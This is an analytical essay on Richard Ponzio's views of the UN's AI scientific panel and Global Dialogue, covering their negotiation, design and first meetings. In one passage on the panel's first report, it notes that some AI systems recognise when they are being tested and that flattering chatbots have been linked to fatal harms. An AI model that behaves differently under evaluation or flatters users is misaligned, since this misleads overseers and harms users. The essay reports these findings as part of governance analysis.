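# Richard Ponzio on the Global Digital Compact's AI scientific panel and global dialogue

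## What the Compact promised and where Ponzio has commented on it

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on cooperation over digital technology. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York. It covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety, data and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments promised to create a scientific panel to assess AI and a global dialogue in which governments and others could discuss how to govern it. The Assembly set up both in August 2025.

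Richard Ponzio directs the Global Governance, Justice & Security Program at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. He commented on these plans while they were being developed. He welcomed both bodies but wanted the panel to do more than the Compact described, and he argued that the panel and the dialogue needed an international AI agency alongside them.

### A promise without legal force

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which lists 56 "actions" on development, peace, technology, youth and UN reform. The Assembly adopted the whole package as resolution 79/1. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that it was adopted by consensus, although Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others had proposed a last-minute amendment. The amendment would have ruled out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and given priority to deliberation between governments,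 reducing the role of civil society and companies.

UN negotiators often close a text by "silence", meaning that a draft stands unless some states object before a deadline. More than ten states broke the silence on the Compact before the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Consensus in September therefore meant only that no government was prepared to block the text.

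No state had to sign or ratify the Compact, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. Euronews (2024) wrote the day after its adoption that it was unclear whether member states would carry it out. The follow-up clauses give them considerable discretion, since governments agreed to implement the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities".

The Compact's lack of legal force mattered less for the two AI bodies, though, because the General Assembly can create a panel or a forum itself by passing another resolution. Much of the Compact instead asks governments or companies to change their own conduct, which a non-binding text can only urge them to do. For example, it calls on social media companies to give users safe ways to report abuse. For the AI bodies, the lack of legal force becomes a weakness later, when governments decide whether to take part, pay and act on what they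 hear.

### What the text says about AI

AI governance is the last of the Compact's five objectives. In the adopted text, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments set themselves four aims under this heading:

- to assess where AI is going and promote scientific understanding of it;
- to make different countries' approaches to governing AI compatible;
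- to help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI systems;
- to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The Compact includes a commitment to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with members from a balanced spread of regions and disciplines. The panel is "to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and it is to draw on existing initiatives and research networks. The Compact also includes a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", to be held alongside existing UN conferences.

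The Compact devotes one sentence to each body. It does not specify how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them, how often they would report, or what governments would have to do with their reports. Leaders left those questions to negotiators and asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators (the diplomats who steer such talks), one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out the terms with governments and outside groups.

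The panel serves the first of the four aims, and the Dialogue serves the second. For the third, leaders asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways of financing AI capacity in developing countries. The fourth got no institution of its own, though the Assembly later made transparency and oversight one of the Dialogue's topics. The agency Ponzio proposes, which would monitor the industry's safeguards, can be read as an attempt to fill that gap.

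The High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General set up in 2023, recommended both the panel and the Dialogue, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. UN Geneva (2025) traces them to the group's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Ponzio was commenting on a plan that already had official backing, and his own contribution was what he wanted to add to it.

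### From promise to resolution

It took eleven months to turn the two sentences into institutions, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The negotiation dates below come from the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Compact |
| 17 January 2025 | First informal consultation |
| 1–21 February 2025 | Organisations send in written views |
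| 28 February 2025 | Elements papers (outlines of a possible text) |
| 19 March 2025 | "Zero draft", the first full text |
| 15 May–17 July 2025 | Four revised drafts |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 |

The zero draft alone went through five readings between 1 April and 12 May. UN Geneva reports that all member states endorsed the final resolution. According to the UN General Assembly's record, however, the Assembly adopted it "without vote", so no government had to declare itself for or against.

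The opening paragraph of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to the non-military domain. The Compact's sentences on the panel and the Dialogue contain no such limit, and the addition bears on what Ponzio hoped for. The limit was already in the fourth revision of July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

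Governments launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. The panel presented its first report at the first full Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, as IISD reported. Leaders scheduled the next step, a high-level review of the Compact, for the Assembly's eighty-second session, between September 2027 and September 2028. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

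### Ponzio's background

Ponzio came to AI from peacebuilding and UN reform. According to his Stimson Center biography, he spent two years as a Fulbright fellow in Islamabad and then, from 1999 to 2009, held UN policy and planning posts in Afghanistan, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands and New York. At the US State Department he worked in the conflict and stabilisation bureau. He was later a senior adviser in the office of the Special Representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, where he coordinated the New Silk Road initiative under Hillary Clinton and then John Kerry. He has a doctorate in politics and international relations from Oxford, and his book *Democratic Peacebuilding* (2011) is about Afghanistan and other fragile states.

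After leaving government, he moved to The Hague Institute for Global Justice, where he directed the Albright-Gambari Commission. The commission, which the institute ran in partnership with Stimson, reported on the reform of global institutions in 2015. Many of his later publications continue this work with proposals for changing the UN, which he times to its anniversaries and summits.

He also co-directs the Global Governance Innovation Network, which brings academic research on international institutions to the people who make policy in them. Stimson runs the network with six partners, including Leiden University, the Brazilian institute Plataforma CIPÓ and the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS). ACUNS's *The Global Governance Innovation Network* reports another ninety-five partner institutions worldwide.

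This history shows in his arguments about AI, which rest on what international bodies have done in other fields, above all climate science and nuclear energy, and much less on technical detail about AI systems. Those bodies have long records, so his claims about them are easy to check. Whether AI is similar enough to climate or nuclear energy for the comparison to hold remains an open question.

### Who speaks in which text

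Ponzio was working on AI governance before the Compact existed. On 11 November 2023 he moderated a roundtable on the subject at the Paris Peace Forum. On 26 March 2024 he and his co-authors published "A Breakthrough Opportunity for Global Governance", which proposed new international institutions for regulating AI and for peacebuilding. Project Syndicate's *Richard Ponzio* page lists Mubarak Al-Kuwari as the article's first author.

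The fullest statement of his position is the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, whose named authors are Ponzio, Nudhara Yusuf, Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng. Stimson published it in September 2024 with two partners from Qatar, the Doha Forum (a policy conference) and the Global Institute for Strategic Research (a think tank). The four worked from the third revision of the draft Compact, which is why they write of going beyond its "current description" of the panel. Their recommendations include a broader panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a public-private partnership to widen access to AI, and the agency.

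Only one of the main texts, Correio Sabiá's *AI raises concerns for its potential to change the 'nature of warfare'*, gives Ponzio's views without co-authors. The Brazilian news outlet based it on an interview with him on 2 October 2024, ten days after the summit. He called the UN's discussion of AI in the Compact "a first step", but described the document as "merely a non-binding principles pact, with aspirational goals and commitments". He wanted governments to move on to "serious governance structures". He also acknowledged that "there is no global consensus on the types of regulation" and that the discussions were at an early stage, which is somewhat at odds with the demand for a new agency.

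The interview needs some care as a source. The English text calls the Compact the "Global Digital Pact", which suggests a translation back from Portuguese, so its exact wording is not very reliable. The outlet also says that 187 states signed the Pact for the Future, but the Assembly adopted it by consensus, without signatures.

In that conversation, Ponzio worried most about war. He feared that autonomous technology, especially when combined with weapons of mass destruction, could become terrifying very quickly. The August 2025 resolution excluded that subject from the remit of both new bodies. The published interview covers the agency and the countries that take no part in international talks on AI, but does not mention the scientific panel.

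Ponzio's views on the panel therefore have to come from joint work. The most recent full statement is *Embracing the Innovation Imperative*, an opinion article published by the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS) on 6 August 2025. He wrote it with Al-Kuwari of the Doha Forum and Mohamed Ali Chihi of the Global Institute for Strategic Research. Their three organisations were behind the 2024 report. They called the Compact's description of the panel "limited" and quoted the adopted wording as evidence, so they were still making a criticism first prompted by a draft.

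The article appeared 20 days after the fourth revision of the resolution and 20 days before the Assembly adopted the final text. Its three authors presented their ideas as a contribution to the talks that Spain and Costa Rica were leading. But written submissions had closed in February, and the co-facilitators had already issued a first draft and four revisions, so there was probably little left to influence. The article does not discuss those drafts. It repeats the 2024 report's account of what the panel should do almost word for word and still responds to the single sentence in the Compact, so it should not be read as a judgment on the panel that the UN was about to create.

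Ponzio's commentary from after the event is in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 with Ponzio as the first of six named authors. The report is mainly about peace and security and how far governments have carried out the Pact for the Future. Ponzio and colleagues found no progress or a decline on 200 of the 452 indicators they assessed. They proposed ten "flagship commitments" for governments to concentrate on before the 2028 reviews, choosing them for existing momentum and political will. One is the Pact's action on science, technology and human rights, under which they list the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

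## The scientific panel: a wider task than the Compact gave it

Ponzio proposed a scientific panel on AI a year before governments adopted the Compact. In the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, he and three co-authors called for an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel to support the AI agency they were also proposing. They argued that because of "knowledge asymmetry", public officials and any future agency would know too little about AI to regulate it well.

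The panel would include leading research scientists, some of whom had warned about AI's risks, along with innovators from industry and owners of information infrastructure. It would write comprehensive reports and answer policymakers' technical questions quickly. The panel and other technical experts would also work out the finer points of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

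Ponzio and his co-authors loosely modeled their 2023 proposal on the IPCC. The IPCC is "intergovernmental" in that governments are its members and approve its main conclusions. The 2023 proposal listed scientists and businesspeople as members and gave governments no stated role in approving anything. In 2024 they dropped the old name and applied their ideas to the panel in the draft Compact.

### How limited the Compact's task was

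The Compact asked the panel only for assessments. The Stimson Center's 2024 report also called for the panel to produce "knowledge products", a phrase it did not define, and to make policymakers more aware of AI risk, principles and regulations. The aim would be to understand and address the effects of digital technology on the world's social, economic, political and natural systems.

The 2025 article for IPS calls the Compact's description of the panel "limited" without saying what is missing, but comparing the two tasks suggests two omissions. The Compact's panel would study AI and its effects, while the article's panel would also study the rules that governments and companies have made for AI. It would also give advice, since the article refers to its "analysis and recommendations", whereas the Compact does not mention recommendations.

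The complaint is weaker on the range of effects the panel should study. A panel that assesses AI's "impact" can hardly leave out jobs, elections or electricity use, so the four "systems" add little to what the Compact already allowed.

Advice is the more contentious addition. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that such a body should address the questions policymakers face but not prescribe answers, because doing so would undermine its scientific credibility and draw it into global politics. That objection applies to recommendations but much less to the rest of what Ponzio wanted, since a panel can report which regulations exist and whether they work without telling any government to adopt one. Such a survey may be more useful to a ministry with few AI specialists than another account of what the technology can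 do.

### The IPCC as a model

Governments first help define the questions for an IPCC assessment. Scientists then work in groups on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, relying mainly on peer-reviewed research. Governments review the drafts, and representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years.

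The long procedure gives governments a stake in the result, since a state that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. Pouget and colleagues credit this buy-in with bringing IPCC findings directly into national and international policy. But the procedure also involves some political bargaining over the science, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

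AI changes too fast for such a cycle. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report from the panel that the UN eventually created, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double between ten and eighteen times in a six-year cycle. The usual source material is also a problem, because much of the important research on advanced AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals and companies keep much of the latest data to themselves.

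In their 2025 article, Ponzio and his co-authors propose the IPCC as a model and, in the next sentence, call for an "agile and fast-paced approach" that evaluates AI continually. They do not explain how a panel could follow the IPCC model and also move quickly. On the kindest reading, they wanted the panel to have the IPCC's standing as the reference that everybody in a debate uses, without its procedure. The 2023 report supports this reading, because it compares the two panels by purpose. But much of the IPCC's standing with governments comes from its procedure, so a faster panel would need another source of authority.

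Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single body could manage it, so they recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved. A separate body led by independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI, building on the international safety report that the UK government had commissioned from a team under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might weaken the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

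The next year Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to fit both demands into one institution. Robert Trager of Oxford worked on both papers. The proposal has these parts:

- a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to government or industry, who would write an annual report;
- four working groups, which would publish drafts of their own reports twice a year, before the expert committee had reviewed them;
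- an advisory council of 40 member states, which could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, amend its wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the final version.

This comes closer than anything Ponzio published to reconciling his two wishes. Policymakers would get technical findings twice a year, and no single government could block the annual report, as one can when approval requires consensus. The weak point is that twenty-seven governments on the council could amend a finding that the experts believed to be correct.

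The Assembly created a panel of scientists instead of taking either route. The panel reports annually and needs no government's approval for its text. In June 2026, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dispute behind this choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance. Global North countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

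Oweke sees a dilemma for every body of this kind, because heavy government involvement damages its scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The UN panel's design strongly favours credibility. Giving the panel the speed Ponzio asked for meant leaving out the feature that most distinguishes the IPCC.

### A scientific body inside the agency it advises

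Ponzio and his co-authors also wanted the panel to be a subsidiary of their proposed agency and to receive administrative support directly from it. The agency would campaign for AI regulation and monitor companies' safeguards, so the panel would depend on an organisation with a stake in its findings. If the panel found that a safeguard the agency had endorsed did not work, the agency would have a reason to delay the report or move staff to other subjects. Even if it never did so, companies and sceptical governments could say that it might. The IPCC does not have this problem in the same form, because it is separate from the UN climate convention, whose negotiators use its reports.

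The authors answer that a scientific panel needs a "policy platform" as the main user of its work, or its analysis may have no effect. This argument has considerable merit, because an agency could put precise questions to the panel and turn the answers into guidance or checks on companies. The panel itself later described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but the evidence may come too late. A body with the authority to act at once would at least shorten the delay.

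The Stimson Center's 2024 report describes a useful precedent in its chapter on weapons but does not apply it to AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a Scientific Advisory Board, which tells member states about new technologies and risks. The report credits the board with helping to keep the chemical weapons treaty relevant. So scientists can do useful work inside the organisation they advise. But the board serves a treaty whose prohibitions its members have already accepted, whereas governments still disagree about what, if anything, to prohibit in AI.

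The reply shows that a panel needs a committed reader, but not that the reader should control it. The Assembly could require an agency to respond publicly to each report while itself keeping control of the panel's appointments and funding. That would give Ponzio most of the policy impact he wants and remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

It would also be easier to negotiate. According to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article, governments wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds. Governments wanted the UN's role to be administrative and logistical, and they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, though that office still coordinates it. As a partial safeguard, the staff who help edit and draft the panel's reports answer to the panel on content. If governments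 were this wary of one small office, they would probably not give the panel to a new agency with a regulatory agenda.

### The panel the Assembly created

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for a panel of 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its leaders may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

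| | What Ponzio and his co-authors wanted | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Reports and other knowledge products, with rapid answers to policymakers' questions | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Subject | AI risks, principles and regulations, and effects on four kinds of system | Existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
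| Advice | Analysis and recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Military AI | Technical questions about autonomous weapons (2023 proposal) | Excluded |
| Home | A subsidiary of the international AI agency | Within the UN, with support from the Secretariat |

The thematic briefs come closest to the rapid answers in the 2023 proposal, although Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The resolution does not specify how the panel should settle disagreements or review drafts. Oweke attributes this vagueness to political expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides such rules.

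More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. When the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 states in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

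The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer also quoted the American side as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that are open to influence by authoritarian regimes. The United States also complained that the selection lacked transparency. Most of its allies disagreed. The European Union, speaking also for Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and others, welcomed the panel and called on its members to protect their independence. Britain asked the members to agree on working procedures and publish them.

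The American objection is a problem for Ponzio's design because it was aimed at a panel that has no power over anyone and is not allowed to recommend policies. The charge of overreach would have been easier to make if the same scientists had belonged to an agency set up to promote regulation. American opposition also matters more than one vote suggests, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, according to an estimate in the panel's report. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on the panel.

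### The first report

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Four months from first meeting to publication is very fast by the IPCC's standards. The panel could move this quickly because it summarised existing research, some of it from the safety report that Bengio also leads, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. The United Nations (2026) announced that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

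Its central finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the results that governments see. Some systems can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI.

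Although the resolution did not adopt Ponzio's wording, the report covers all four of his "systems":

- **Social:** Chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs have been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.
- **Economic:** American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect.
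- **Political:** AI makes persuasive and misleading content cheaper to produce and target, and the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could weaken democratic accountability.
- **Natural:** Demand for energy, water and minerals is rising, but nobody has a standard way to measure it across an AI system's whole life.

The report also covers regulation. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company promises, and found little evidence about how well they work. It plans a separate brief on the question. The panel did this under the narrower mandate, though it is close to the work on "principles and regulations" that Ponzio thought the Compact had left out.

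The panel has also applied the ban on prescription fairly loosely. It wrote that a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer measures, and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. Because the panel is itself a UN body, its favourable view of a UN forum will not persuade those who already think the UN is overreaching.

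The military exclusion has been much firmer. The panel left out autonomous weapons entirely, as well as chemical and biological risks in the military domain. It could still discuss misuse by non-state groups, and it listed the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks among the questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence. The military dangers that most worried Ponzio are therefore largely outside its scope.

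The panel's claim to independence is weakest on money and outside interests. The resolution directed the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or in-kind support for the first report. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* pointed out that a panel warning about concentrated power itself relies on three rich governments and "a private fund rooted in technology-sector wealth". By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

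Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish what they disclose. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews disclosures in confidence. Conflicts of interest would have been a bigger problem under the 2023 proposal, which set aside seats for industry figures and included no rules on such conflicts.

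At the launch, Guterres urged leaders to use the shared evidence "to act together, and without delay". The resolution requires the panel to present its findings to the Global Dialogue each year, but it does not require any government to respond to them.

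## The Global Dialogue and the countries left out

Ponzio's case for a UN forum on AI starts from the number of countries left out of existing initiatives. In their 2025 article for IPS, he and his co-authors wrote that the Global Dialogue was designed to engage 118 member states, mainly in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. He had used the same figure in his interview with Correio Sabiá, where he said that "7 countries dominate this space". A few governments were setting rules for a technology that would affect everyone, and the countries left out were already members of the UN.

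### Where the number comes from

The figure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The group took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and counted which governments were parties to each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20 (both 2019);
- the Council of Europe group that drafted a convention on AI (2022–2024);
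- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were parties to none of these, and another 44 were parties to only one or two. Almost all of the 118 were in three regions.

| UN regional group | Member states | Parties to none of the seven |
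|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Ponzio had the number right but described it loosely. He said in the interview that the 118 countries "are not participating in any international forum", but the advisory body's count left out regional initiatives, such as the African Union's, and the UN's own texts, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. All 118 countries have a seat in the Assembly. Ponzio also spoke of at least seven forums that had "emerged overnight", but several of the seven are documents, two date from 2019, and the advisory body presented them only as a sample.

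His remark about seven dominant countries needs more correction. The seven countries that were party to every initiative were the members of the G7, namely Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to them all. The count measures how many initiatives a country joined, which is a poor guide to its power over AI. The list includes Italy but omits China, which has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second only to the United States.

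The complaint still holds after these corrections. Nearly nine in ten African states were outside all seven initiatives, and the advisory body thought this had affected their agendas. It found that major initiatives gave little attention to some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict. The number is now old, however. The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months, and governments have since joined new groups led by the United States and China.

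### The Security Council as a warning

Ponzio told Correio Sabiá that governments should build inclusive institutions and "avoid the mistakes we made when we established the Security Council in 1945". Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule when 51 states founded the UN. Five countries took permanent seats on the Council with a veto. UN membership has almost quadrupled since then, but the Council has grown only once, in the 1960s, when it gained four temporary seats. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members, so the countries that benefit most from the existing arrangement can block reform.

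He feared the same would happen to AI institutions. If a few states design them, he warned, the others will not see them as legitimate, and "we will need decades to undo the mistakes we make now". Security Council reform illustrates the problem. Governments carried it over to the next session at the same meeting where the General Assembly created the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Japan, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, complained that the current session had produced no substantial outcomes.

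The comparison between the AI clubs and the Security Council is imperfect, because the Council can bind every UN member and its founders wrote their privileges into a treaty. Most of the seven initiatives are voluntary, and several are open to new members, although the advisory body doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough. Permanent unfairness is a greater danger in an institution with real powers, such as the agency Ponzio wants.

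The veto granted in 1945 also had a purpose. It helped keep the great powers in the UN, whose predecessor, the League of Nations, the United States had never joined. Anyone designing an AI institution faces a similar problem in keeping the United States and China involved. Ponzio wanted to avoid the Security Council's exclusivity, but he did not explain in the interview what would persuade the strongest states to accept a more equal arrangement.

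### More than an invitation

The Stimson Center's 2024 report calls for "meaningful participation", which means more than inviting people and achieving a basic geographic balance. It recommends a "decolonial approach", in which those who make decisions about technology take into account the history and present struggles of the Global South and of underrepresented groups. This would mean involving minority groups, humanitarian organisations and people affected by a technology from the start, and asking who would bear any future harm. Without this, the authors argue, discussions tend to reinforce ideas from the Global North and existing inequalities of power.

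Developing countries used the same phrase when the Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq named "meaningful participation" as a core priority, along with help in building AI capacity.

The standard is difficult to apply because it has no threshold, so organisers and critics could always disagree about whether it had been met. It is easier to test by looking at who chooses the topics, whether poorer delegations can afford to come, and what happens to their contributions afterwards.

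The report also proposed that the Dialogue consider, as "a key agenda item", making the scientific panel a subsidiary of the International AI Agency. Discussing this there would have given every government a say in the design of the new system. But the Assembly decided where to put the panel in the same resolution that created the Dialogue.

### A forum that cannot decide anything

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting includes a session for senior government figures, a presentation by the scientific panel and discussions by theme. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, which governments do not have to approve.

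The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity;
- social, cultural and other effects;
- the compatibility of different countries' rules;
- human rights;
- transparency and human oversight;
- open-source software, data and models.

New institutions are not on the list, but the co-chairs could probably fit the subject in because the Dialogue's general purpose includes discussing international cooperation.

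The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had recommended two meetings a year and suggested that one could concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. It also wanted governments to voluntarily share reports of AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Assembly chose one meeting a year and left out the incident reports.

Negotiators also dropped a more ambitious plan for follow-up. The third revision of the draft resolution provided for consultations on a separate resolution about AI governance, but the fourth removed them, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will inform the high-level review of the Compact.

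### Two days in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first full meeting after the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This gives Ponzio's argument some support, because a forum limited to countries that already have advanced AI would probably have had different priorities.

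The first full meeting took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts the number of national delegations at 163. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service counted more people and over 170 countries. All 193 member states were entitled to come, and some accounts wrongly say that all of them did. The Dialogue largely achieved the attendance Ponzio hoped for, since at least 88 of his 118 countries were there even if all 30 absentees implied by the UN's figure came from that group.

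Delegates discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also called again for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue does not cover military AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The European Union warned against a race to the bottom.

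Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning a basic level of compatibility between national systems. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that groups of willing states could build it from shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. This would not require every government to agree on how strictly to regulate AI.

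The main result was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, published on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Closing the gaps between countries needs sustained investment and cooperation.
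- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these statements, and none commits a government to spend money or change a law. Child protection seems the most promising subject for a real agreement, since G7 leaders had issued a declaration on it three weeks before the Geneva meeting.

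Tanner and colleagues also summarised an anonymous discussion among policy specialists later in July. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see where they would lead.

### Attendance and influence

The Dialogue comes closest to meaningful participation in who sets the agenda. One of the first co-chairs came from El Salvador, and for 2027 the Assembly's president appointed as co-chairs the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the UN's smallest members. Funding is weaker, because the resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries but creates no fund for it. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora called for a dedicated trust fund like the one that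 supports the IPCC.

It is harder to tell whether contributions make any difference. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, recalled that civil society groups had been consulted on the Compact but saw little evidence that their views influenced the negotiations. They wanted the Dialogue to explain how it used submissions. Recording a small state's concern in a summary is somewhat better than leaving it out, but it does not oblige anyone to respond.

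The larger objection is that taking part in the Dialogue gives a small state little influence over the few countries and companies that build advanced AI. A government without the computing power of the United States or China can ask for safer systems or cheaper access, but it has little to withhold if it is refused. Company leaders can also talk to governments in more exclusive settings. In June 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other firms had a working lunch with G7 leaders. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council in September. Ponzio had used the Council as a cautionary example.

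Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating international AI governance is premature, and that a variety of separate efforts better suits a complex and fast-changing technology. That is a fair argument against giving the UN a monopoly, but governments can talk in the Dialogue and still work in smaller groups.

Ponzio's best reply is that governments have less reason to enforce a rule they had no part in making, and that companies can move to places where it does not apply. His 2024 report calls such moves "forum shopping". The advisory body similarly thought that "red lines", or absolute prohibitions on certain uses of AI, could be enforced only with worldwide support and monitoring.

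How much broad consent matters depends on the rule. It matters a lot for incident reporting, the protection of children and limits on how people use AI, which all need action in many countries. A limit on training the most powerful systems could begin with two governments and a handful of companies. Other states' consent would matter more later, as the technology became cheaper and spread. Universal membership therefore gives the UN a weaker claim over the most urgent decisions about advanced AI than Ponzio suggests.

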